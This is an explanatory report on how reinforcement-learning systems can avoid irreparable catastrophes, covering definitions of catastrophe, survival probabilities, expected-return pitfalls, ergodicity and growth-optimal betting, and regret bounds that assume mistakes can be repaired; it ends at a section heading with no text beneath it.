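# Avoiding catastrophe in automated sequential decisions

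## What counts as a catastrophe in a sequence of decisions?

In a sequential decision problem, a person or a piece of software makes a series of choices, and early choices can change the situation in which later ones are made. Software now makes or proposes such choices in factories, vehicles, hospitals, financial trading and online advertising. Most of its mistakes are minor. A badly chosen advertisement loses a click, and the software can choose again for the next visitor. But no later decision can undo a car crash or a patient's death, and a system that learns by trial and error can cause one while it is learning. Researchers call such outcomes catastrophes, though they don't all define the word the same way.

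### A machine that sets its own speed

A controller might choose once an hour whether to stop a cutting machine, run it slow or run it fast. The *state* is the information the controller has about the machine at the start of the hour, such as the wear on the tool and the temperature of a bearing. The *action* is the choice it makes. The *reward* is a number given at the end of the hour, in this case the value of the parts made, which is 60 euros for a slow hour and 100 for a fast one. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "run fast while the bearing is below 70 degrees, otherwise run slow". If the chances of the next hour's wear and temperature depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model in the field.

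The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards often count for less, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives the usual formula as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 15 steps away counts for 0.86 of its full value. One can also read γ as the chance that the run continues for another step, so 0.99 suits a machine with about a hundred hourly steps left. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, the average over all the ways a run might turn out. Researchers disagree about whether that average gives enough weight to catastrophes.

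Our controller starts without information about how quickly running fast wears the machine. It can learn a policy from the rewards that follow its own actions, using a family of methods called *reinforcement learning*. To learn, it has to *explore*, for instance by running fast for an hour on a warm bearing to see what happens. *Regret* measures the earnings lost while learning, as the gap between what some reference policy would have earned and what the learner did earn. If the best policy would have made 2,000 euros on the first day and the controller, still exploring, made 1,700, its regret is 300. If the speed affected only the current hour's output and not the machine's later condition, the task would be a *bandit problem* (named after slot machines), a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards.

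An *absorbing state* is a state that the system cannot leave. A wrecked machine is in one, since it stays wrecked and earns nothing whatever speed the controller picks. In the textbook treatment, reaching an absorbing state ends the episode, and a new episode starts from a fresh initial state. This is harmless in a simulator, but a factory would have to buy a new machine to start again.

Real factories face a version of this choice. *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems* (Drent, Drent and Arts, 2023) models equipment such as wind turbines and cutting tools, which earn more at higher speed but also wear faster. Maintenance happens only at dates fixed in advance. The best policy slows production as the equipment nears failure and speeds it up as the maintenance date approaches. In the paper's numerical studies, adjusting production this way raised profits by an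 average of 50% over a fixed rate. Failure can be very expensive. The paper cites up to 72,000 euros an hour for unplanned downtime of the lithography machines that print computer chips. But a new unit is installed at the next maintenance date, and production starts again.

### Three meanings of the word

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean "any kind of irreparable harm", whatever its size. A breakdown that costs 72,000 euros an hour does not count, but serious medical errors, the crash of a single robotic vehicle, discriminatory sentencing and autonomous weapon accidents do. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a car that cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. The sentencing example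 shows how much this meaning can differ from ordinary usage. Nobody can give back years spent in prison, yet an unjust sentence need not be rare, it is small on the scale of a society, and a designer who never thought of it will not have forbidden it.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes two common ways to model irreparable harm. One is a trap, a state with poor rewards and no way out, like the wrecked machine. The other is a reward with no lower limit. In the paper's own model, a decision can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. Making up for a loss of a million therefore takes at least a million perfect decisions, and because losses are unlimited, no fixed number of decisions is sure to be enough.

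Research on extreme values also applies the word "catastrophic" to losses that can be fully repaired. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, define catastrophic risk as risk of very low frequency and very high severity. They apply their method to a financial firm that has sold an option, a contract that lets the buyer purchase a share at a fixed price half a year later. The firm trades every week to cover what it may owe, and the learning problem is to keep the worst shortfalls small. With the share starting at 1,000, the best policy leaves an average shortfall of about 40 in the worst 0.1% of cases. Such a loss is extreme compared with the firm's usual results, and Davar and colleagues also have in mind that a run of such losses could contribute to ruin. But a solvent firm that suffers one pays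 what it owes and keeps trading.

In the third usage, a human overseer decides what counts as a catastrophe. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained software to play Atari video games while a person blocked certain moves. They defined a catastrophe as anything the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian. Atari games have no such outcomes, since researchers do not mind if a program dies millions of times, so Saunders and colleagues chose some events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the paddle was not allowed to come close to the bottom of the screen. This is harmless in the ordinary game and an untrained program does it constantly, so a catastrophe in this sense need not be rare, large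 or irreparable.

Philosophers have not settled the word either. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, a survey of the question, starts from the train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning. In one year 552 people died on Austrian roads, and few would call that a catastrophe. He goes through three attempts to say what the difference is:

- Martin Peterson sets a threshold: an outcome is catastrophic if its utility, a numerical measure of how desirable it is, falls at or below some value n. The verdict then depends on what counts as one outcome. If a single decision to raise the speed limit causes 155 road deaths over four months, they may count together as a catastrophe; if they have no common cause, they may not.
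- Ralph Keeney compares risks with the same expected number of deaths and ranks the more concentrated one as more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is thus more catastrophic than one certain death. This needs exact probabilities, which are missing for many of the risks that people worry about most.
- Richard Posner requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with the events before it. That fits Kaprun well, but a programmer would struggle to turn "seems discontinuous" into a test that a controller can apply.

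Stefánsson does not choose among them. None of the three depends on whether the harm can be repaired. They sort outcomes by how bad, how concentrated or how abrupt they are, but someone designing a controller for sequential decisions also has to ask what the controller can still do afterwards. In this report, *catastrophe* therefore means harm that no later decision can repair, and a loss that is only rare and very large will be called a rare, very large loss.

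Whether a harm is repairable still depends on whose decisions are being considered. If a machine burns out, its controller's run ends permanently, but the company can buy another machine. Stefánsson similarly observes that a toddler's death is a catastrophe for the parents but typically not for society. Anyone who models such a problem has to decide where the system ends and who bears the harm, because the mathematics doesn't determine either.

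### How small risks add up

Suppose that every hourly decision carries the same small probability p of destroying the machine, independently of the others. The machine gets through one decision with probability 1 − p, through two with (1 − p)², and through T decisions with

(1 − p)^T.

The *survival probability* is the chance that the controller gets through all its decisions without losing the machine. Suppose the risk p is one in 10,000 at each decision, and the controller makes 10,000 hourly decisions, which takes a little under fourteen months of continuous running. The survival probability is then 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Loss becomes more likely than survival after about 6,900 hours. To have a 99% chance of getting through the same 10,000 decisions, the controller would need a risk of about one in a million each time. With a risk of one in a thousand, its chance would be about 1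 in 22,000.

The same arithmetic applies to regulators. Stefánsson notes that an authority that assesses chemicals one at a time and ignores risks too small to matter can end up permitting a set of chemicals whose joint risk is far from negligible. We can infer little about the total risk from a limit on the risk of each decision unless we know how many decisions there will be.

Assuming that the risks are independent is convenient but not necessary. The 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues lets the risk differ from step to step and defines the risk at step t, p_t, as the chance of catastrophe at that step given that none has happened yet. By the ordinary rules of conditional probability, the chance of surviving every step is then the product of all the (1 − p_t). Dependence can still change the answer a lot. If there is an even chance that the machine has a hidden flaw, and the only risk is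 a two in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each hour when the flaw is present, then the risk in the first hour is one in 10,000, as before. But the chance of surviving 10,000 hours is now about 57%, because each hour survived is some evidence that the flaw is absent.

Even if the risk shrinks as the controller learns, it may not shrink fast enough. If the risk in hour t is 1/(t + 1), both the hourly risk and its average fall towards zero, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T hours is only 1/(T + 1), so the machine is almost certain to be lost eventually. If the risk is 1/(t + 1)² instead, that chance stays above one half however long the run. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* chance of catastrophe to approach that of a trusted supervisor, rather than just requiring a small average risk.

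### Catastrophes that are settled early

The formula counts the decisions that cause catastrophe, which are not always the ones just before the visible damage. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb, which has not hit anything yet but will, even under full braking. At a typical hard-braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 31 metres to stop, so the last decision that could have prevented the collision by braking came about 30 metres earlier. A state is called *irrecoverable* if it is not yet harmful but is certain to lead to harm whatever the controller does. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if failure must come within k steps under any control. On the irreparable-harm meaning, the catastrophe happens when the system enters an irrecoverable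 state, before the crash.

The decisive mistake can come just before a catastrophe or long before it. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just before it is enough to prevent it. In Pong, for example, the paddle can always move up a moment before it enters the forbidden zone. But when a player loses a point in the same game, the fatal error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) searched intensive-care records for dead-ends, conditions from which a patient with sepsis will die under every possible later treatment. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. These estimates come from past records, so they could not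 be checked by treating the same patients differently.

Chance makes it harder to decide which states count as catastrophic. Fatemi and colleagues use the term "dead-end" only for states where the bad outcome has probability one, but in many dangerous states the probability is lower. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) therefore works with states from which the system can recover with high probability, and the designer has to choose how high.

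The number of steps between the decisive action and the damage largely determines which safeguards can work. A person who watches the system and blocks the next action can stop a locally avoidable catastrophe without much understanding of the task. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes of this type, so their overseer needed no skill at the games. When a catastrophe becomes unavoidable well before the damage, the safeguard has to step in while everything still looks normal, which requires either a forecast or an estimate of danger learned from past failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses forecasts and assumes that harm follows within a fixed number of steps of entering an irrecoverable state. A car, for example, needs to look no further ahead than the time it takes to stop completely. The paper's simulated robots looked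 ten steps ahead. Errors carry over from each predicted step to the next, so forecasts are least reliable for the catastrophes that become unavoidable longest before the damage.

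## Does maximising expected reward ignore catastrophes?

Several groups of researchers argue that maximising expected return, the usual aim of reinforcement learning, doesn't keep a system away from catastrophe. If it did, there would be much less need for forecasts and human overseers. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) write in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* that maximising the expected discounted payoff "ignores low probability catastrophic events". Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) raise a subtler objection in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. An expected value averages over infinitely many runs, but a patient, or the owner of a single robot, gets only one. In the average, successes in other runs can outweigh a disaster, but they don't help the person who suffers it.

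### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for every time step on the way. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. A successful direct trip therefore earns 90 points and a safe trip earns 80. If a trip that ends in destruction earns nothing, the direct route averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points, so it has the higher expected reward. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

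The comparison of 89.1 with 80 covers a single trip. Over N trips, the robot collects its 90 points on trip k only if it has survived all k trips, which has probability 0.99^k. Its expected total on the direct route is therefore

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^N) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^N),

against 80N on the safe route.

| Trips | Chance that the robot survives going direct | Expected total, always direct | Expected total, always safe |
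|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 8,910 | 80,000 |

The safe route is ahead from 23 trips on. The direct route can never bring in more than 8,910 points on average, however long the robot works. This calculation includes no penalty for destruction and no dislike of risk. A 1% risk of destruction reduces the robot's expected future earnings by 1%, which is a large loss over a long working life.

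The crossing point depends on whether the number of trips or the working time is fixed. If the robot works for a set time, it can make two direct trips for every safe one, and the safe route does better only after about 1,900 time steps.

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, finds the same kind of caution in a more general model. The state is a whole number that measures the distance to a catastrophe at zero, and the reward for a move is the change in that number. In one version, the safe move adds 1, while the risky move adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. Chen computed the best policy for a *risk-neutral* planner, one that ranks options by expected reward alone. The planner takes the risky move far from zero, but takes the safe move in the 30 states where a single loss would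 cause the catastrophe, even though the safe move's average gain is about a fifth as large.

### Where the loss goes missing

The direct route is better only when the calculation leaves out the robot's future, for example because the horizon is short. Consider a planner that knows there will be exactly 100 trips and can change route along the way. Going direct gains 9.1 points on average on the current trip but reduces the robot's expected later earnings by 1%, so it is better only while those earnings are below 910 points. They are about 852 points with ten trips left after the current one, and about 932 with eleven. The best plan is therefore to take the safe route 89 times and the direct route on the last 11 trips. This earns 8,053 points on average, compared with 8,000 for always taking the safe route, and has about a 10% chance of destroying the robot.

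The planner's choice is correct given its figures, which put the robot's value at zero after trip 100. If the company could sell the used robot for more than 910 points, going direct would not be worthwhile on any trip.

Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor γ per trip and no fixed end, always going direct is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) and always going safe is worth 80/(1 − γ). The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.919. If γ is the chance that the work continues for another trip, this means an average working life of about 12 trips. The direct route is better below this threshold (817 against 800 at γ = 0.9), and the safe route is better above it (8,000 against 4,477 at γ = 0.99).

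Engineers can easily discount future rewards more heavily than they intend. A discount factor of 0.99 seems mild, but if it applies at every time step, it compounds to 0.90 over a direct trip and 0.82 over a safe one, and the direct route comes out ahead by roughly two to one. An engineer who lowers the factor to speed up training also makes losing the robot count for less, perhaps without noticing. Baumann and colleagues list how to treat the discount factor properly among their open questions.

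The third way to ignore the future is to reset the simulator with a new robot before every trip. The direct route then averages 89.1 and the alternative 80, so the learner learns to go direct. That would be the right policy for a company with an endless supply of free robots, and most guarantees for learning algorithms rely on an equivalent assumption.

So in the robot's case, the loss is hidden by the horizon, the discount or the reset, not by taking an expectation. Taking an expectation doesn't hide the loss in the model Brázdil and colleagues use to make this criticism either. They represent failures as absorbing states with no further reward, so a failure lowers the expected payoff by all the reward it cuts off, but the payoff leaves out any other harm. In a small example from their paper, one action earns 1 point and leads to failure half the time, while the other leads to a safe state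 with no further reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, repeating the first action until it fails is worth 1.9 points on average, and stopping at once is worth nothing. The policy with the highest expected payoff is therefore certain to fail. Brázdil and colleagues respond by limiting the probability of failure directly, but a designer could also try to include the missing harm in the reward.

### Putting a price on destruction

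Suppose the robot's designers keep the one-trip account but subtract a penalty of C points if the robot is destroyed. The direct route is then worth 89.1 − 0.01C, so the safe route is better only if C is above 910. The planner's calculation gave the same figure, because the penalty stands in for the later earnings that a one-trip account omits.

The right penalty depends on the probability of the event. If the designers believe the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the penalty has to exceed 9,910 points for the safe route to have the higher expected reward. In general, for a risk p, it must exceed 10/p − 90. But p is the number the designers are least likely to know. At a true risk of 1%, a robot has a 37% chance of completing 100 direct trips without incident. A learner that estimates the risk from such a record will estimate it as zero, and then no penalty will change its choice.

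Setting a very high penalty as a precaution can stop the robot from making any trips, because even the safe route will have some risk. If that risk is one in a million per trip, any penalty above 80 million points makes it best for the robot never to leave the depot.

Between these extremes, the penalty determines how much ordinary reward the planner will give up to avoid harm. For a robot, the replacement cost is a reasonable guide. If the crowd were at risk instead and the designers set the penalty for a death at a million points, the planner would accept any risk of death below about one in 100,000 per trip to save its ten time steps. Over 100,000 trips at that risk, the chance of at least one death is 63%. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car with a high average return although half its journeys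 end in a crash. The average can be high only if the reward for arriving fast outweighs the penalty for crashing, in which case I would blame the reward before the averaging.

### When winnings compound

A long horizon was enough to make the direct route worse in expected total because no trip can earn more than 90 points. Where each reward grows with past success, a longer horizon can make the problem worse. Both papers by Baumann and colleagues use a coin toss introduced by Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory. A player starts with 100, and each round their wealth grows by 50% on heads or shrinks by 40% on tails. The average factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, a loss of about 5% a round.

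After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, and only one of them is above 100. After 1,000 rounds, the mean is around 10²³, but the median player has almost nothing, and only about one player in 7,000 has more than they started with.

Baumann and colleagues call a reward process *ergodic* if the average over many runs at any one time equals the average over time along a single long run. The coin toss fails this test no matter how long one waits. The robot that always goes direct also fails, because its first trip averages 89.1 points across runs while its long-run average is zero. The 2026 paper also gives a weaker definition, which compares the two averages only at late times. The robot meets this one, because by then it is gone in almost every run and both averages are zero.

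This would no longer hold if earnings compounded. If every direct trip raised all later earnings by 2%, the robot's expected earnings would grow by about 1% with every trip, since 0.99 × 1.02 is just under 1.01. Its chance of surviving 1,000 trips would still be about 1 in 23,000. The second complaint is justified here, because maximising the expected total favours a policy that almost surely ends in destruction, and favours it more strongly over a longer horizon.

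The coin toss contains no catastrophe, because wealth never reaches zero and two heads more than make up for one tail. But it shows how a learning algorithm behaves when a few lucky runs dominate the average. In a 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, to choose what share of its wealth to stake in each round. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times, for 1,000 rounds each. With a starting wealth of 100, the median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. Across one million runs, the mean was about 48,010. PPO had found a policy with a high average result under which nearly every player loses almost everything.

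### Optimising growth instead

The remedy in the 2023 paper is to reward the change in the *logarithm* of wealth. At full stake, heads then counts +0.41 and tails −0.51, so the bet is a bad one. For a stake of share F, the average change per round is

½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F),

which is highest at F = 0.25. This is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. In the long run it almost surely leads to more wealth than any other strategy, as *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) notes. With logarithmic rewards, PPO reached a median of 5,645. A player who always staked exactly 25% would typically reach about 50,000, so the learned policy was still well short of the best one. In some training runs PPO settled on staking nothing.

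The logarithm suits the coin toss because wealth there grows by multiplication. For other tasks, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, propose an objective that mixes the two aims:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λ × long-run growth rate,

with λ between 0 and 1. When rewards compound, the geometric mean estimates the growth rate. For one head and one tail it is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95. Ordinary rewards can be negative, which rules out taking roots directly, so Sheng and Baumann add up the rewards over a window of N steps, take the Nth root of the total's absolute value and restore the sign. They tested this on two standard simulations. In Lunar Lander, where a program lands a spacecraft, every non-zero λ they tried beat ordinary multi-step learning. In Cart-Pole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart, most did.

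We can learn little about catastrophe from these results. The signed root shrinks very large losses just as it shrinks very large gains. With the two-step window of the Lunar Lander test, for example, a total of −100 enters the growth term as −10. The logarithm of wealth, by contrast, falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The theory behind the method also assumes that the system can get from any state to any other, which is not true once a machine is wrecked.

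Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, change how programs are trained without changing the reward. The programs choose between multiplying wealth by 1.2 for certain and a gamble that halves it with probability p and otherwise doubles it. The gamble has the higher expected value when p is below 0.53, but the higher growth rate only when p is below 0.37. Programs that trained on one decision at a time switched to the safe option when p was near 0.53. Programs switched closer to 0.37 when each training episode repeated the decision several times.

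Repetition does not change which option has the higher expected final wealth. It makes the largest wins so rare that the learner trains mostly on typical outcomes. Caution that depends on this rarity is fragile, since PPO's coin-toss training included enough lucky runs to make it overrate the risky stakes. A learner that never encounters the rare wins is also likely to miss rare catastrophes.

### The defence of expected utility

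Many economists reject the claim that problems like the coin toss discredit expectations. In expected utility theory, a decision-maker assigns a utility to each final outcome and picks the option with the highest sum of probability times utility. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that this requires no assumption about how a process behaves over time. The theory applies to a single decision by one person, even if that person never experiences the average outcome. Someone who dislikes the coin toss may have a utility function that rises more and more slowly with wealth, in which case maximising expected utility can lead them to turn down the full stake.

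Maximising growth leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility when utility is logarithmic. Peters's *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) describes its criterion as mathematically equivalent to the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. Toda's *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) works through the choice between a risky fund and a safe one. To maximise growth, an investor puts a share of wealth in the risky fund equal to its expected extra return divided by the variance of its returns. For a common family of utility functions, maximising expected utility divides that share by the investor's degree of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Maximising growth is therefore not an especially cautious policy. If the risky fund returns 5 percentage points more than the safe one with a volatility of 20%,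 a growth-maximiser borrows money to invest 125% of its wealth in the risky fund, while an investor with a risk aversion of 3 invests 42%.

Maximising long-run growth can also lead to ruin. Doctor and colleagues imagine someone with $10,000 who faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power of −200,000. After three rounds, A leaves a thousandth of a cent, while B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's tiny chance of near-total loss outweighs its likely gains. Over tens of thousands of rounds, that loss would probably occur and leave B worse than A, but here there are only three. Maximising long-run growth means assuming an endless horizon, which can mislead as badly as assuming a single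 trip.

The defence works for expected *utility*, but reinforcement learning usually maximises expected *reward*. Designers often define reward in points or money without checking whether twice the total is twice as good, and the coin-toss problem then remains. Other researchers keep the reward but replace the average over all outcomes with another measure, such as the average over only the worst outcomes.

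### Gambling near ruin

Even a planner that takes full account of a catastrophe may choose a riskier move when it is close to one. Chen also studied versions of the model in which every action moves the state closer to zero on average. In one, the safe move subtracts 16. The risky move adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, an average loss of 18. The penalty for reaching zero is 100,000 points, and the discount factor is 0.95. The optimal planner mostly takes the safe move when it is far from zero, but takes the risky move in the 16 states nearest to zero.

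At a distance of 10, for example, the safe move leads straight into the catastrophe and has a value of about −95,000. The gamble also leads there with probability 0.6, but otherwise it moves the planner to a distance of 40, which gives it a few more moves. The gamble's value is about −87,000. In all 69 declining configurations that Chen tested, the optimal planner gambled in the states nearest to zero. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience without a model of the environment, produced the same pattern.

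A larger penalty would not stop the planner from gambling. Under Chen's conditions catastrophe is inevitable, so the planner can only delay it. Discounting makes delay valuable because a catastrophe ten moves later counts about 60% as much. The gamble is arguably sensible if all catastrophes are equally bad, as they are in the model. In practice, a failed gamble may do more harm than the failure it was meant to prevent, as when a driver with failing brakes tries to overtake.

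The result comes from a model with one dimension, two actions and a single boundary, and it depends on the planner having no way to stop the decline. If the planner had an extra action that let it stay in place, that action would be worth zero, far better than −87,000, and the optimal planner would take it. A trading program with mounting losses has such an action only if its designers let it close its positions and stop.

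## Why do most learning guarantees assume that every mistake can be repaired?

The planners in the last section knew how likely each outcome of an action was. A learner starts without that knowledge and usually finds out what an action does by taking it. Researchers have proved many guarantees for such learners, mostly upper limits on regret, but nearly all hold only where no single mistake does lasting harm. Plaut and colleagues object that nobody wants a surgical robot to try all possible behaviours. Theorists still have a good reason to assume that mistakes can be repaired.

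### Optimism about untried actions

Suppose a controller picks one of ten cutting speeds each hour and earns between 0 and 1, and its choice has no effect on later hours. It has tried nine of the speeds, and the best averages 0.6. An *optimistic* learner scores every option by the highest value that fits its data. For the untried speed that value is 1, so an optimistic controller tries that speed next. If the speed turns out better than 0.6, the controller has found an improvement. If not, it has lost less than an hour's earnings and gained data about that speed.

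The range of values that fit the data narrows with every trial. Suppose a speed's score after n trials is its average so far plus 3/√n, and the controller already knows that the best speed earns 0.6. A speed that really earns 0.2 scores below 0.6 after about 56 trials, for a total loss of about 22. A speed that earns 0.55 takes about 3,600 trials to score below 0.6, but each trial loses only 0.05. The learner abandons terrible options quickly and spends most of its experiments on options nearly as good as the best. This works because a bad trial affects only the hour in which it happens, but the optimistic learner will try the tenth speed even if doing so wrecks the machine.

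*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Jaksch and Ortner) extends the idea to MDPs with an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It then considers every MDP that fits these counts within a margin of error, picks the one that allows the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that MDP until it has enough new data to recompute. An action it has never taken could, given the counts, lead straight to the best state. The real MDP is very probably among those that fit, so the optimistic estimate is at least roughly as high as the true optimum. Regret is therefore at most roughly the amount by which the learner's reward falls short of its estimate, and every shortfall produces data that narrow the margins.

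### Limited losses and fresh starts

The argument works only if the loss from any one trial is limited. In bandit problems, theorists usually limit the reward. EXP3, a popular algorithm for cases where an opponent sets the losses, assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1, so trying each of ten options once adds at most 10 to the total loss. This rules out a single loss that outweighs everything the learner gains before and after it.

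Liaw and Plaut point out that a limit on the *expected* loss from each action is enough. Their model has no such limit, because a situation can be arbitrarily unlike the familiar ones and the loss from acting can grow in proportion to the difference. Suppose the difference is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each term adds 1 to the expected difference, which is therefore infinite. Any learner that always acts in the first round then has infinite expected regret.

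In an MDP, limiting the reward per step does not limit the loss from a mistake, because an action that loses nothing today can lead to a state that yields no reward ever again. The simplest remedy is to assume a reset. UCBVI, which Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017, learns in episodes of H steps and starts afresh after each one, like the simulator that supplied a new delivery robot for every trip. If each step earns at most 1, the worst mistake loses H units of reward, and no harm can outlast the episode in this model. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the best achievable regret grows as √(HSAT) for S states, A actions and T total steps. With 20-step episodes, 10 states and 2 actions, this comes to about 20,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

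Outside a simulator, somebody has to carry out the reset. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies learners that can enter states they cannot leave without outside help, such as from a human supervisor. It therefore evaluates an algorithm mainly by how good the learned policy is after each intervention. The paper calls these states irreversible, but a person can still repair the harm, so they are not catastrophes in the sense used here.

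### A way back from everywhere

UCRL2 does not need resets, but it assumes that the MDP is *communicating*, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. (Many papers also call this property ergodicity, but Baumann and colleagues use that word for something else.) The *diameter* D is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. Auer and colleagues explain that a learner may enter a bad part of the MDP while exploring and need about D steps to get back, so one mistake can add about D units of regret. Their limit on regret is of the order of DS√(AT).

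If the company replaces a wrecked machine after 500 hours, D is at least about 500. With 10 states and 2 actions, the limit on loss then exceeds T, the most a learner could lose, until T reaches about 50 million hours, or 5,700 years. If nobody replaces the machine, D is infinite, so the guarantee sets no limit on the loss.

A way back is also of little use if it is too long. *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Liu and Su, 2020) describes a world with a poor region and a rich region, joined by a path of N states, with a penalty of one unit for crossing each. A learner in the poor region with N steps or fewer left has no reason to set out. Ending up there was irreparable for that learner, even though the MDP is communicating. Theorists usually deal with this by assuming that the run is much longer than the diameter.

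Recent work still makes this assumption. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls a learner "no-regret" if its average regret vanishes in every communicating MDP of a given class. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) derives a simple upper limit on the best achievable rate of regret, and that limit grows with D³.

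Dropping the assumption weakens the possible guarantees even when there is no trap. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the learner can earn a guaranteed average of 1/2 per step. It can also try to reach a state that earns 1, but each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε that could be zero. The learner cannot distinguish a tiny ε from zero however often it fails, so an efficient learner has to keep trying. The paper proves that such a learner's regret cannot grow as slowly as it can in communicating MDPs, where logarithmic growth is possible.

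### Regret along the learner's own path

Theorists can also assume repairability through the way they measure regret. Suppose the best policy for the cutting machine earns 0.8 an hour over 10,000 hours, and a learner wrecks the machine in the first hour. Auer and colleagues compare the learner's earnings with what the best policy would have earned from the start, which gives a regret of about 8,000.

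*Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) uses a different sum:

[V\*(s₁) − V(s₁)] + [V\*(s₂) − V(s₂)] + …

Here sₜ is the learner's state at step t, V\* is the best discounted return from that state, and V is the return of the learner's policy at that step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first hour adds at most 80 to the regret. Every later hour adds zero, because even the best policy earns nothing with a wrecked machine. Liu and Su convert the best discounted return into an hourly average before subtracting the actual reward, which gives a regret of at most 0.8.

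An older algorithm, MBIE, has a guarantee of this type, which Auer and colleagues contrast with their own. *Asymptotic optimality* is another such guarantee. It requires a learner's policy to become as good as the best one available from the learner's current situation. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) acknowledges that an agent would count as optimal after walking into a "hell" that it cannot leave.

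Such a measure is a reasonable way to judge whether the learner is now choosing well, but a low figure does not show that the learner has avoided doing damage in the past.

The issue also arises in bandit problems when an opponent can react to the learner's choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, construct an opponent that looks only at the first action. If that action was y, the learner loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. Standard regret compares each choice with the alternatives in the same round, after the same history. Every alternative gives the same loss, so the regret is zero. Arora and colleagues therefore define *policy regret*, which compares the learner's losses with those it would have had under another sequence of actions, given how the opponent would have reacted to that sequence.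 If the learner picks y first with probability p, its expected policy regret over T rounds is about pT.

"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" proves that no bandit algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every opponent that adapts to the learner's past actions. Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the losses depend only on the last m actions. The learner then repeats each action in long blocks, so that the effects of earlier choices wear off, and its policy regret over T rounds grows as T to the power 2/3. Limiting the opponent's memory also assumes that mistakes are repairable, because a mistake stops affecting the losses after m rounds.

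### What sublinear regret permits

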